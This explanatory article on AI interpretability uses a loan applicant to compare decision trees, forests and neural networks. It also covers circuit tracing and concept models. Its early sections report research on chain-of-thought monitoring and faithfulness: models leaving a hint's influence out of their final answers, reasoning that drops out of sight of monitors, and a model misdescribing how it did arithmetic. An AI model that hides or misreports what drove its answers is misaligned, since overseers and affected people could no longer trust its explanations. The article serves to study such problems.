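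The reasoning mentioned the professor in 73% of cases. This doesn't establish that the reasoning was faithful, because a model can mention a hint without accurately describing how it affected the answer. To check, the researchers needed to find where in the network the hint had its effect, but seven different tests failed to isolate a compact location. The effect may be spread across the network, or the tests may be too weak to find it. The monitor succeeded, but it is still unknown whether the reasoning was faithful.

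Li and colleagues suggest that researchers accompany each claim with a "licensing statement" listing which links in the argument they have tested and which they have assumed. Their example is a university that uses the same model as a tutor. The study's evidence justifies using the monitor to flag answers swayed by a supposed authority, in cases like those tested, but not showing students the reasoning as an account of how the tutor reached its answer. The same two conclusions would apply to Ana and the risk officer.

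Both studies are small, and their monitors are no longer the best available. Li and colleagues expect newer models such as GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5.5 to make better monitors, and acknowledge that imperfect monitoring can be useful. A better monitor would change the result on security flaws, but it would not change faithfulness, because a monitor can succeed by looking only at the answer.

### How faithful is written reasoning?

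Several groups tried to measure this in 2026, mostly with hints like the professor's. If a hint changes the model's answer, a faithful account should mention the hint. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) tested 12 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, on 498 questions with six types of hint. In 10,276 of the cases used for the main measurement, the model switched to the wrong answer the hint suggested.

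Acknowledgement rates ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Model size made little difference. The type of hint mattered more. Models acknowledged unauthorised access to the answer key 79.4% of the time, but a claim about their own previous answer only 35.5% of the time.

By a rough keyword count, the models mentioned the hint in about 87.5% of their reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the final answers that users see. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B mentioned it in 93% of its reasoning texts and in none of its answers. If the lender's model behaved this way, the risk officer's monitor might easily find the influence of Ana's neighbourhood, while the letter to Ana would leave it out.

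These percentages depend heavily on the judging method. In a companion paper, *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026), Young applied three methods to the same 10,276 texts. A search for set phrases rated 74.4% of them faithful. Adding a panel of three language models for the unclear cases raised this to 82.6%, while Claude Sonnet 4 alone rated 69.7% faithful. Qwen3.5-27B ranked first of the 12 models by the panel method and seventh by Claude's ratings.

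Much of the disagreement was over what counts as acknowledging a hint. A phrase search accepts any mention of the hint, whereas Young asked Claude whether the reasoning depended on it. When the hint was an expert's opinion, the panel method rated 97.3% of texts faithful and Claude rated 53.9% faithful. Chen and colleagues had reported in 2025 that DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged hints 39% of the time, compared with 74.8% in Young's study by Claude's judgement. This difference does not show that reasoning became twice as faithful in a year, because Young's hints were more explicit and the model may have been updated in the meantime.

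A different approach is to ask whether the reasoning helps an observer predict what the model would do in a related case. Ana's question about her debt is of this type. Someone who knew only that a model had refused her couldn't say whether it would approve her without the debt, but someone who knew that a missed payment was enough for refusal could. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) turns this into a score:

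score = (prediction accuracy with the reasoning − accuracy without it) ÷ (1 − accuracy without it)

If an observer correctly predicts 60% of the model's answers without the reasoning and 75% with it, the score is 0.15 ÷ 0.40, or 37.5%. In the paper, explanations helped observers predict the answers of every model evaluated. This is encouraging for people in Ana's position, but an explanation can help predict a model's answers without accurately describing the computation that produced them.

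In *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability*, Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2026) measured both qualities in the same models. They used this score for faithfulness. For monitorability, they checked whether a monitor that saw only the reasoning could detect when a cue, such as the user's political leanings, had changed the answer. They then trained three models to reason more briefly.

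Faithfulness fell significantly in 11 of 15 settings. Monitorability mostly remained, except when the reasoning became very short. One sentence is enough to disclose that a model went along with the user, but explaining a medical prediction may take much more.

However, most of the lost faithfulness came from the models becoming less consistent, not from missing explanation, so no text could have predicted their answers well. Before training, one model predicted diabetes for every patient with glucose in the diabetic range and almost nobody else. One of its trained versions predicted diabetes about 91% of the time for patients in the diabetic range, half the time for prediabetic patients and a quarter of the time for patients with normal glucose. Its reasoning still presented prediabetic glucose as the main risk factor. The score fell from 76.7% to 11.8%. A doctor who read one of these explanations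 could not tell that the model might give the opposite answer if she asked again.

### Reasoning that models do not write down

All these measurements assume that the model does much of its reasoning in text. In May 2026 AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, based partly on interviews with 25 experts, concluded that existing ways of overseeing AI largely worked but that the conditions they depend on were likely to erode. By December AISI had results from testing new models before release, and *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected.

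One such property is the need to write out difficult reasoning. AISI had models answer mathematics problems without written steps. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's account of the results, *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). The best model AISI had tested earlier could solve only problems that would take such a student about 6 minutes.

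Competition mathematics is very different from loan applications, and a model that can work without writing may still write when it is allowed to. But if the lender's model began deciding without writing anything down, Ana would lose more than the risk officer. The officer could still use her monitor to examine the model's actions and compare its decisions with what borrowers did. Ana would have no text to read and would need another way to find out why the model refused her.

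## Why a decision tree supplies its own explanations

Anyone with a drawing of the lender's decision tree can follow Ana's path through it to see why the lender refused her, even though the tree produces no written explanation. Her path has two tests, one for high debt and one for a missed payment.

Those two tests are the whole computation, so a list of them with her answers is a complete record of what the model did. The record is faithful by construction, so researchers don't have to check it by running experiments on the model's internals, as they do with a chain of thought. Audemard, Bellart and colleagues (2021), in *On the Explanatory Power of Decision Trees*, call the path through the tree the "direct reason" for a prediction.

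Anyone else with high debt and a missed payment will follow the same path to the same leaf, however long they have been in their job. The feature values on the path are therefore a sufficient reason, meaning that they determine the prediction whatever the other features are.

The claim doesn't imply that the path is short, that every item on it mattered, or that the applicant will learn from it what to do next.

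### What mattered in Ana's case

Ana's path through the tree includes her missed payment and her high debt. The tree refuses everyone who has missed a payment, so her missed payment is a sufficient reason by itself and her high debt is redundant. High debt alone wouldn't be a sufficient reason, because the tree approves people with high debt if they have a clean record and a long-held job.

Changing her answers one at a time gives a matching result. The tree would still refuse her if she had low debt or had been in her job for a short time, but it would approve her if she had no missed payment. Removing the missed payment is the only single change that reverses the decision, so it is her nearest counterfactual explanation.

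Ana could not have worked this out from the path alone. Suppose another applicant, Bea, has missed a payment, has high debt and is new in her job. She follows the same path as Ana and gets the same two-item explanation. But if the missed payment were removed from Bea's file, the tree would still refuse her because of her debt and new job together. She would need a second change to be approved, while Ana needs only one, and they could see this difference only by looking at a part of the tree that neither of them reached.

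Bea's prediction also has two sufficient reasons that can't be shortened: her missed payment, or her debt together with her new job. The second includes a feature the tree never tested in her case.

### Redundant tests are normal

Four of the five paths in the lender's tree, including Ana's, contain a redundant test. These four paths cover six of the eight possible combinations of features.

| Path | Decision | Redundant test |
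|---|---|---|
| High debt, missed payment (Ana) | refuse | debt |
| High debt, no missed payment, short time in job | refuse | missed payment |
| High debt, no missed payment, long time in job | approve | debt |
| Low debt, missed payment | refuse | debt |
| Low debt, no missed payment | approve | none |

The lender could improve the tree by asking about missed payments first. Ana's path would then have a single test, and the tree would have four paths instead of five. But two of the four would still contain a redundant test.

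No tree for this rule can avoid redundancy. In *On Tackling Explanation Redundancy in Decision Trees*, Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva (2022) prove that a tree has no redundancy only if every path is a sufficient reason from which nothing can be removed. The lender's rule has only two such reasons for refusal: a missed payment, and high debt with a new job. Bea fits both, so in a tree without redundancy she would have to follow two paths at once. But each applicant follows exactly one path, so at least one path needs an extra test to keep the two groups apart. Most rules have overlapping reasons like these, so Izza and colleagues expect trees without redundancy to be extremely rare.

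The redundancy also has no upper limit. If a lender refuses anyone with at least one of ten warning signs, a tree has to check the signs one at a time. Whatever order it uses, some applicant will pass the first nine checks and fail the tenth. Her path has ten tests, but the last is a sufficient reason by itself to refuse her. With a hundred warning signs, the path would have a hundred tests. Izza and colleagues prove that this happens in every tree that computes such a rule correctly, including the smallest.

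They then trained trees on 67 public datasets with two programs and checked the paths for redundant features. One program, Interpretable AI, is a product designed to learn trees that people can read. On average, 32.1% of the paths in its trees contained a redundant feature, compared with 46.9% for the other program, ITI. One Interpretable AI tree, which predicted loan outcomes, had 23 paths and was 73% accurate. Redundant features appeared on 73% of its paths, and about a quarter of the features on those paths could be removed.

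The paper also lists 24 trees that people drew or chose for teaching, taken from textbooks, surveys and research articles, and every one has at least one redundant path. A typical example predicts whether someone will read a message from its length, its author and whether it starts a new thread. One path predicts "reads" for a short follow-up from a known author. But the tree also predicts "reads" for a short message that starts a new thread, so it is irrelevant that this one is a follow-up.

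Some newer programs search for the tree with the best possible balance between errors and size. In four published trees from two such programs, between 55% and 75% of the paths still contained unnecessary tests. One of the trees, for the game of noughts and crosses, has a path with five tests where two would be enough. A tree with few leaves can have unnecessary tests in its paths, as the lender's own rule shows.

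### Does redundancy make trees uninterpretable?

Izza and colleagues conclude that trees are not interpretable if interpretability means having succinct explanations. Marques-Silva (2023) goes further in *Disproving XAI Myths with Formal Methods*, listing "intrinsic interpretability" among the field's myths. He says no rigorous definition of interpretability is available, so he equates it with explanations that are short and cannot be reduced further.

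The mathematics is sound, but the conclusion depends on that definition. If a model is interpretable when a person can follow its own computation, a redundant path doesn't make a tree less interpretable. The lender's tree did test Ana's debt, and the path accurately records that test.

The redundancy can still do harm. People tend to assume that every reason in a list contributed to the decision. If the lender tells Ana that it refused her because of "high debt and a missed payment", she may well use her savings to pay off the debt, and the tree will refuse her again because of the missed payment. Izza and colleagues worry that a doctor might focus on unnecessary items in an explanation instead of the symptoms that decided the diagnosis.

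Another of their examples is a small published tree that predicts whether a person will reoffend. It predicts that a 20-year-old with two prior offences and no juvenile crimes will reoffend, and his path through the tree includes all three facts. His clean juvenile record doesn't count against him, because the tree would make the same prediction if he had a juvenile record.

Such paths are easy to shorten. One method tries to remove the features on a path one at a time. For Ana, the software first ignores her debt and follows both branches at the root. Both lead to "refuse" because of her missed payment, so debt can be removed. The software then ignores the missed payment as well and finds a route to "approve", so the missed payment has to stay. What remains is a sufficient reason that can't be shortened further.

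The work grows roughly in proportion to the size of the tree multiplied by the number of features. Training a tree with Interpretable AI took 70 seconds on average, and removing the redundancy from all its paths took an average of 0.06 seconds more. Izza and colleagues accept that this partly supports the ordinary view. They conclude that calling trees interpretable is justified because people can compute rigorous explanations for them efficiently.

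Shortening the explanation concedes a little to the critics. The short version is no longer a transcript of the computation, because it leaves out the tree's test of Ana's debt. Producing it also takes a second procedure, but that procedure works directly from the tree and gives an exact answer, not a guess about what the model would do. The lender could sensibly keep the full path in its records and put the short version in the letter to Ana.

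### Four questions about a prediction

Shortening a path is one of several things an applicant or a lender might want to do with a tree. Barceló and colleagues propose comparing types of model by how much computation it takes to answer such questions. They chose four, and all of them are easy to state for Ana:

| Question | Answer for Ana | Difficulty for a tree |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum change: how few answers must change to reverse the decision? | One (the missed payment) | Polynomial time |
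| Check a sufficient reason: does high debt alone guarantee refusal? | No | Polynomial time |
| Count completions: if the lender knows only that her debt is high, how many of the possible applicants does the tree approve? | One of four | Polynomial time |
| Smallest sufficient reason: what is the shortest list that guarantees refusal? | The missed payment | NP-complete |

"Polynomial time" means that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size, such as its square. In practice, a computer can usually handle large cases.

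The method for finding the minimum change shows why trees are so convenient. It starts at the leaves and works up to the root. Each "approve" leaf gets a 0, because Ana would need no further changes there, and each "refuse" leaf gets infinity, because she can't be approved there. At each branching point, she can keep her actual answer, which adds 0 to the value of the branch it leads to, or change it, which adds 1 to the value of the other branch. The branching point gets the smaller total.

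At the job test, her actual answer leads to "approve", so the total is 0. At the missed-payment test above it, her actual answer leads to "refuse", but changing it adds 1 and leads to the job test, so the total is 1. The missed-payment test on the low-debt side also gets 1. At the root, keeping her high debt gives a total of 1 and changing it gives 2. The result is the smaller total, 1, and the software visited each point in the tree only once.

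The smallest sufficient reason is harder to find. A problem is in the class NP if a computer can check a proposed solution in polynomial time. The NP-complete problems are the hardest in that class, in the sense that a fast method for any one of them would give a fast method for every problem in the class. Nobody has found such a method that works on every case, and most computer scientists believe that none exists.

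The smallest list is hard to find because the result depends on the order in which the software tries removing features. Starting with all three of Bea's answers, it might first remove the missed payment. Her debt and new job together still guarantee refusal, but neither does so alone, so the software stops with a list of two. If it had removed her debt and then her new job, it would have finished with only the missed payment. Both lists are irreducible, but only the second is the smallest. With 30 features, there are more than a billion possible lists.

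"Hard" here describes the worst case. Marques-Silva (2024), in *Logic-Based Explainability*, complains that people in machine learning often take it to mean that practical problems are hard too, when modern solvers deal with many of them quickly. Audemard and colleagues provide some evidence of this for trees. They tried to list every smallest sufficient reason for up to 100 cases per tree, using trees trained on 90 datasets. They succeeded for all but a few cases, and the median time was more than a second on only two datasets. Simply removing one feature at a time also found a smallest reason in many cases.

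So even the hard question is often manageable for a single tree, though not for every model with visible rules. In *Explaining Decisions in ML Models*, Ordyniak, Paesani and colleagues (2025) studied trees alongside sets and lists of if-then rules. Some kinds of explanation are harder to compute for rule sets than for trees, even though rule sets look at least as readable. For neural networks, Barceló and colleagues found that all four questions are hard in the worst case.

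### Deep trees and obscure features

Ana can follow her path because it has only two tests and she knows what both of them mean. Paths in large trees can be much longer. Izza and colleagues trained deep trees on several complicated datasets, and one path in the tree for thyroid disease had 40 tests. Five or six features were enough to guarantee the prediction, so the explanation could be much shorter than the path. In a tree for traffic accidents with almost 10,000 nodes, however, the explanation for a path of 42 tests still needed 10 to 14 features after it was shortened.

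Audemard and colleagues set no limit on the size of their trees. Those trained on loan data averaged about 2,600 nodes and used more than 1,100 yes/no features. A typical irreducible reason for a decision contained 16 features, and a typical decision had about 459 trillion different irreducible reasons. Two applicants with identical answers might therefore receive quite different lists of features, even though both explanations would be true.

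To summarise such a collection, a computer can find the feature values that appear in every irreducible reason, and those that appear in at least one, without listing the reasons. For the loan trees, the median counts were 8 and 226. The lender could tell an applicant about the eight, although they would not normally be enough to guarantee the decision. With trees, it is easier to give a full set of counterfactuals than a full set of reasons. A typical decision had 157 irreducible sets of changes that would reverse it, and a computer can list them all in polynomial time.

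A lender can also avoid the problem by growing a smaller tree. The Interpretable AI loan tree had 45 nodes and was 73% accurate, about the same as the loan trees with 2,600 nodes. The two papers prepared their data differently and may not have used the same loans, so the comparison only weakly suggests that the extra nodes added little accuracy.

How large a tree people can follow is a separate question. Izza and colleagues cite the limits of human cognition as a reason to want short explanations, but their experiments, like those of Audemard and colleagues, measure the trees, not how well people understand them. Neither paper includes an estimate of how many tests or leaves a tree can have before people get lost.

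How large a tree can be and still be understandable depends on the task. A lender's tree with 20 levels of tests can have more than a million leaves. To find out why one applicant was refused, a person has to read at most 20 tests, but to understand the whole model, they have to read the path to every leaf. A tree can therefore remain a decent source of explanations for single predictions even when it is too large for people to use it to understand the lender's overall policy.

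The second advantage, meaningful features, depends on the inputs and not on the tree. Audemard and colleagues also trained trees to tell handwritten digits apart, using individual pixels as features. The trees that separated 4s from 9s were about 95% accurate, and a typical irreducible reason listed 22 pixels that were on or off. Such a reason is as faithful as Ana's path, but most people can't learn anything from it about why an image is a 4. The same would happen if the lender replaced "high debt" with a score from another company's secret model, because Ana could see the test on that score but not how the score was calculated.

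### Forests

Many of the most accurate tree-based models are ensembles, which combine large numbers of trees. In a random forest, for example, each tree votes and the majority wins.

Suppose the lender replaces its tree with a forest of three tiny ones that decide by majority vote. The first refuses anyone who has missed a payment, the second anyone with high debt, and the third anyone new in their job. Ana has missed a payment and has high debt, but she isn't new in her job, so the forest refuses her by two votes to one. Each tree's path still accurately records that tree's vote, but no single path explains the decision. Her missed payment is no longer enough for a refusal, because it accounts for only one vote. Her debt now matters too, since clearing it would get her the loan.

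With three trees, Ana can still work this out. With 500, she would receive 500 paths and a vote count. The record would be complete and faithful, but she would have no practical way to see which of her answers decided the result.

Forests are hard for computers to explain, too. *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?* (Bassan, Amir and colleagues, 2025) compares single trees with forests on the same four questions. In the table, "fast" means polynomial time.

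| Question | One tree | Forest of any size | Forest with a fixed number of trees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum change | Fast | NP-complete | Fast |
| Check a sufficient reason | Fast | coNP-complete | Fast |
| Count completions | Fast | #P-complete | Fast |
| Smallest sufficient reason | NP-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete | NP-hard |

The class coNP is the counterpart of NP in which a computer can quickly check a "no" answer, here by looking at one applicant who fits the supposed reason but gets a different decision. #P contains counting problems, which researchers believe are even harder. Σ₂ᵖ contains problems that would probably remain hard even for a computer that could solve every NP problem instantly.

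Bassan and colleagues prove that all four questions stay hard for forests even when no tree exceeds some small fixed size. The difficulty depends on the number of trees. Every applicant lands on one leaf in each tree, so a computer can answer most of these questions by going through the possible combinations of leaves. Three trees with ten leaves each have 1,000 combinations, but a hundred such trees have 10¹⁰⁰, which is too many for any computer to check.

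Bassan and colleagues advise using a few deep trees rather than many shallow ones. This suits software that has to compute explanations, but it might not suit Ana, who would find a deep tree harder to read. They state that they measure how hard an explanation is to compute, not how well people understand it. Their results also describe the worst case, and other researchers have used logic solvers to compute exact explanations for some forests. Still, a lender that moves from one tree to hundreds can no longer count on reading its explanations off the model, even though every rule in it is visible.

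### What a path leaves open

A path can explain a prediction faithfully even when the prediction is wrong. One of the optimal trees that Izza and colleagues examined, built from the COMPAS data on reoffending, is small enough to memorize, with five leaves, but only 67% of its predictions are correct. Two defendants who follow the same path get the same prediction and the same explanation, even if only one of them reoffends.

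A drawing of the lender's tree shows only part of what is needed to judge its fairness. If the tree tested an applicant's sex or neighbourhood, the drawing would show it, which is an advantage over a black box. But the tree tests time in the job, and younger people have generally had less of it. A path that includes "short time in job" does not show how many young applicants the tree rejects, or whether they would have repaid. The lender needs figures for each age group for that.

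A path does not establish causes either. The tree has learned only that missed payments and defaults tend to occur together. Missing a payment may lead to further trouble through fees and higher interest, or an unstable income may cause both the missed payment and the default. In the second case, deleting the record of the missed payment would change the tree's decision without making Ana any more likely to repay.

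She can't go back and make the payment on time, but she can check whether she really missed it. If the credit bureau has made a mistake, she can tell from the path exactly which entry to dispute, and correcting it will get her the loan.

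## Why a neural network does not

Suppose the lender replaces its tree with a small neural network that makes the same decision for all eight combinations of features. As before, yes counts as 1 and no as 0. The network has two units, h1 and h2, and each replaces a negative total with zero. This step is called ReLU, short for "rectified linear unit".

```
h1 = relu(3m + d − j + 1)
h2 = relu(m + d + 3j − 1)
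refuse if h1 + h2 is at least 3
```

| m | d | j | h1 | h2 | Total | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | yes | 4 | 4 | 8 | refuse |
| yes | yes | no | 5 | 1 | 6 | refuse (Ana) |
| yes | no | yes | 3 | 3 | 6 | refuse |
| yes | no | no | 4 | 0 | 4 | refuse |
| no | yes | yes | 1 | 3 | 4 | refuse |
| no | yes | no | 2 | 0 | 2 | approve |
| no | no | yes | 0 | 2 | 2 | approve |
| no | no | no | 1 | 0 | 1 | approve |

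For Ana, h1 = 3 + 1 − 0 + 1 = 5 and h2 = 1 + 1 + 0 − 1 = 1. The total is 6, so the network refuses her. She can check every step on paper, and the record of those steps is as faithful as her path through the tree. But she can't tell from it which of her answers led to the refusal.

Neither unit corresponds to a reason Ana would recognise. The first, h1, mixes all three answers and counts a new job in the applicant's favour, although a new job never helps anyone get this loan. The second is 1 for Ana, whom the network refuses, and 2 for an applicant it approves, whose only problem is a new job. In the table, h1 is at least 3 exactly when the applicant has missed a payment. But Ana would need the other applicants' results to see this pattern, because her own 5 could have come from many mixtures of answers.

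### Looking for a sufficient reason

Sufficient reasons and counterfactuals depend only on which applicants get which decisions, and the network and the tree make identical decisions. Ana's missed payment is therefore still enough for a refusal, and removing it is still the only single change that would get her the loan, though both facts are harder to find with the network.

In the tree, software can ignore Ana's debt by following both branches of the debt test. The network has no branches to follow, because both units use every feature. To check that the missed payment is enough for refusal, the software can keep that answer fixed and try every combination of the other two features. All four combinations, with totals of 4, 6, 6 and 8, lead to refusal. With 30 features, the other 29 have about 537 million combinations, and each further feature doubles the number.

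A shortcut works in this case. If the applicant has missed a payment, h1 is at least 3. Since h2 is never negative, the total must also be at least 3.

The same shortcut fails on a slightly different question, whether a clean payment record and low debt are enough to guarantee approval. They are, because the total for such applicants is either 1 or 2. But the shortcut adds their highest possible h1, which is 1, to their highest possible h2, which is 2, and the result of 3 would mean refusal. No applicant can reach both maximums, because the first requires a long-held job and the second requires a new one. Larger networks have many more conflicts of this sort, and resolving them can again mean working through a huge number of combinations.

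### The same rule, written differently

The network is less mysterious than it looks. Before the ReLU step, its two formulas add up to something simple:

(3m + d − j + 1) + (m + d + 3j − 1) = 4m + 2d + 2j

ReLU changes this total only for the applicant who answers no to everything, from 0 to 1. The network therefore refuses people exactly when 2m + d + j is at least 2, which is the single-unit rule from the first section. The lender could print this rule as a scorecard, with two points for a missed payment, one for high debt, one for a new job, and refusal at two points or more.

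Ana has three points. She can see at once that her missed payment is enough for a refusal, and that clearing her debt would still leave her with two.

A network with two units can be readable too. Suppose the lender uses these weights instead:

```
h1 = relu(m)
h2 = relu(d + j − 1)
refuse if h1 + h2 is at least 1
```

Now h1 is 1 when the applicant has missed a payment, and h2 is 1 only when she has both high debt and a new job. Each unit corresponds to one of the rule's two reasons for refusal. The decisions are the same as before.

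So interpretability depends on how a function is written, and the same function can have readable and unreadable versions. Ordinary training rewards correct predictions, and both two-unit networks make the same predictions, so training does not favor the readable one. For a network with millions of weights, usually nobody knows whether a short version exists.

### How hard the questions become

Barceló and colleagues asked their four questions about neural networks and single units as well as trees. A single unit here is a weighted score with a threshold, like the scorecard. In the table, "fast" again means polynomial time.

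| Question | Tree | Single unit | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum change | Fast | Fast | NP-complete |
| Check a sufficient reason | Fast | Fast | coNP-complete |
| Count completions | Fast | #P-complete | #P-complete |
| Smallest sufficient reason | NP-complete | Fast | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |

In the last entry, the smallest sufficient reason problem is at the second level of the polynomial hierarchy, a series of increasingly hard complexity classes with NP and coNP at the first level. All four results for networks match those for forests of unlimited size.

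The smallest sufficient reason is easier to find for a single unit than for a tree. Software can rank an applicant's answers by how many points each contributes to the decision, then take them from largest to smallest until the outcome is certain. For Ana, it stops after the missed payment. Counting completions is hard for single units in general, but manageable when the points are small whole numbers, as on the lender's scorecard.

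Networks are harder to explain because their units can act as logic gates. The unit relu(1 − m) turns a yes into a no, and relu(d + j − 1) gives 1 only when both answers are yes. A network that combines such units can represent any logical formula without being much larger than the formula. A fast method for explaining every network would therefore solve NP-complete logic problems quickly.

A few layers are enough for this. Barceló and colleagues did find a difference between shallow and deep networks when they used a finer measure of difficulty. Finding the minimum change is harder for networks of 36 layers than for networks of 6, if the weights have few digits and a standard type of assumption in the field holds.

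These worst-case results cover every possible network, including ones built to encode a difficult puzzle, and the lender's trained network might be much easier to explain. Some questions are also easy for any network. With 30 features, the lender can test every change to one feature by running the network 30 times, and every pair of changes with another 435 runs. Ana's counterfactual would be among the first 30. The search takes a lot of computation only when an applicant needs many changes at once.

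The common belief that decision trees are easier to explain than neural networks had rested mostly on intuition. Barceló and colleagues provide results that support it, though they don't claim to have settled what interpretability means.

A tree can lose its advantage when explanations only have to hold for realistic inputs. A sufficient reason ordinarily has to hold for every combination of features, including combinations that never occur. Suppose banks won't lend to people new in a job, so none of them has high debt. A clean payment record then guarantees approval among real applicants, though it doesn't in the full table. *Hard to Explain* (Amir, Bassan and Katz, 2024) studies explanations that use a second model to decide which inputs are realistic. If the second model is a neural network, finding the minimum change for a tree becomes NP-complete, and finding the smallest sufficient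 reason and counting completions become as hard as they are for a network. If the second model is a tree, the questions stay in their original complexity classes.

The lender could describe its realistic applicants with a one-line rule, but telling realistic images from unrealistic ones may take a much more complicated model than the original task did.

### Can a network be rewritten as a tree?

*Neural Networks are Decision Trees* (Aytekin, 2022) showed that any neural network has an exactly equivalent decision tree. If trees supply their own explanations, this result might seem to remove the difference between the two kinds of model.

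The construction relies on the fact that a ReLU unit either passes its total on or outputs zero. The tree tests each unit in turn to see which applies. Once it has tested all of them, no ReLU steps remain, and the network's output is a plain weighted sum. Here is the tree for the lender's original two-unit network:

```
3m + d − j + 1 > 0?
├── yes: m + d + 3j − 1 > 0?
│        ├── yes: refuse if 4m + 2d + 2j ≥ 3   <- Ana
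│        └── no:  refuse if 3m + d − j + 1 ≥ 3
└── no:  m + d + 3j − 1 > 0?
         ├── yes: refuse if m + d + 3j − 1 ≥ 3
         └── no:  approve (no applicant arrives here)
```

The tree is correct for every applicant, but each of its tests mixes all three features, unlike a simple test such as "High debt?". Ana therefore learns very little from being told that she passed them. The fast methods for explaining trees don't work on this tree either, because they rely on each test using only one feature.

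The tree also grows quickly, because each new unit can double the number of leaves. Aytekin points out that a first layer of 64 units gives at least 2⁶⁴ branches, about 18 quintillion, and calls this "already intractable". Some branches, like the empty one above, have conditions that contradict one another, and software can remove them. For smooth alternatives to ReLU, an exact tree needs infinitely many branches, which Aytekin concedes may not be useful.

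Converting a very small network to a tree can be informative. Aytekin trained one to approximate the curve y = x². Its tree had 16 leaves, and removing the contradictory branches left five, each with a straight line for one stretch of the curve. The stretches met at −1.16, 0.11, 0.32 and 1. These boundaries aren't symmetrical around zero as the curve is, so the tree showed that the network had missed the symmetry.

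Villani and McBurney (2023), in *Unwrapping All ReLU Networks*, proved this formally for ReLU networks. They describe such trees as white boxes that let people fully understand a network's overall behaviour, but also say that finding and storing all the regions is a challenge. Jaakkola and Lee, in *Locally Constant Networks*, worked in the other direction and showed that M units are enough to represent a tree with 2ᴹ leaves, so 30 units can represent a tree with more than a billion leaves. A network is in effect a very compressed form of such a tree, and converting it back undoes the compression.

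One path was enough for Ana in the lender's original tree, but her path through the converted tree contains a test for every unit in the network. If the network has 10,000 units, she gets 10,000 tests, each a weighted sum of her features, followed by one more weighted sum. This is roughly the network's own calculation in a different format, so it won't help her if she couldn't follow the network.

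The best recent method of converting a network into a decision tree makes the tree smaller but does not shorten the path each case follows through it. Monke, Fresz and colleagues (2025), in *Efficiently Transforming Neural Networks into Decision Trees*, build only the branches that the training data reach, and add others if a new case needs them. From tests on smaller networks, they estimate that converting a network with 10,000 hidden units would take between 3 and 30 minutes and need 31 to 630 gigabytes of memory, whereas an earlier method would take about 6 × 10⁴⁹ years.

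Monke and colleagues acknowledge that the interpretability of these trees "remains theoretical in nature" unless people simplify them further. They simplify the trees by reading each feature's contribution from the weighted sum at the leaf. Ana's missed payment contributes 4 and her debt contributes 2, which add up to her total of 6. But a reader can't tell from those two numbers alone that the network would refuse her even without the debt.

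### Tracing a single answer

The complexity results don't rule out understanding a particular network. Training may have given it a mechanism that people can describe, even if no method finds such mechanisms in every network. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) describes what researchers at the AI company Anthropic found when they looked for such mechanisms in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial language model from 2024.

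A single unit in a language model often has several unrelated functions, which makes units hard to interpret individually. The researchers therefore trained a "replacement model" to reproduce the outputs of many of the original's units using 30 million simpler components, of which only a small number are active at any time. They call these components "features", but the components are internal to the model, not inputs such as an applicant's debt. Many correspond to a recognisable idea, such as Texas. People label a component by reading text that activates it.

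For one prompt, the researchers then calculate how strongly each active component influenced the others and the answer. The result is an attribution graph, a diagram of the steps between the prompt and the output. When the model had to name the capital of the state containing Dallas, the graph showed components for Dallas activating components for Texas. The Texas components then combined with components for "capital" to produce "Austin". The graph also showed a more direct route from Dallas to Austin.

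The graph describes the replacement model, so the researchers checked it against the original model. They suppressed the Texas components and activated the ones for California, and the model answered "Sacramento". This is good evidence that the original used an intermediate step about the state.

Lindsey and colleagues also studied how the model added 36 and 59, and found two routes operating at once. One estimated the size of the answer, while the other computed its last digit, 5, from the final digits 6 and 9. Together they gave 95. When asked how it had got the answer, the model described the method children learn at school, adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1 and then adding the tens. This description was plausible but didn't match what the model had done, and nobody could have discovered the mismatch from the text alone.

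Lindsey and colleagues report that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even the successful graphs capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. They expect the successes they published to be a biased sample, since they could only write about what their tools could detect.

In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) tested their largest replacement for a smaller, 18-layer model on prompts where that model's top choice for the next token (a word or part of a word) was right but not highly confident. The replacement made the same choice in 50% of cases. Each graph therefore includes correction terms that make its numbers match the original model's for that prompt, but nobody can interpret those terms. The graphs also take attention patterns as given. Attention is the part of a language model that moves information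 between words, so a graph can show that information moved but not why.

The graphs are also large. Software removes the least important parts, typically cutting the number of components by a factor of ten while losing about 20% of the explained behaviour. The pruned graph can still contain hundreds of components and tens of thousands of connections. Anthropic reports that people needed a few hours to make sense of the graph for a short prompt.

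A lender couldn't routinely explain refusals to applicants this way. If it refuses 250 people a month, spending a few hours on each would require several full-time specialists, and most applicants might still not get a satisfactory answer. The method suits a researcher who is investigating a few important cases and can run further experiments to test hypotheses drawn from the graph.

The figure of a quarter dates from March 2025 and may no longer hold for the best tools. Other groups have since used the method. Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* applies it to a case researchers already understood, which makes a misleading graph easier to recognise.

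### Training a network to use named concepts

An alternative is to train a network so that its intermediate values have a meaning from the start, like the units in the readable version of the lender's network. In a concept bottleneck model, the first part of the network estimates concepts that people have chosen, and the second part predicts the output from those estimates. A lender's model might read an applicant's bank statements, estimate how strongly they indicate missed payments, high debt and a new job, and combine these estimates in a weighted sum.

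*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes how Guide Labs used this idea for Steerling-8B, a language model with eight billion parameters. Nobody had a list of concepts large enough for general text, so the team built one. Their software extracted hundreds of millions of tags from documents, merged them into more than 33,000 concepts, and used these to label over a trillion tokens of text for training.

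Steerling-8B has a concept module between the main body of the network and its output layer. The score for each possible next word is exactly the sum of the contributions that pass through this module, so no separate method has to estimate them. An engineer can also strengthen or suppress a concept directly to change the output.

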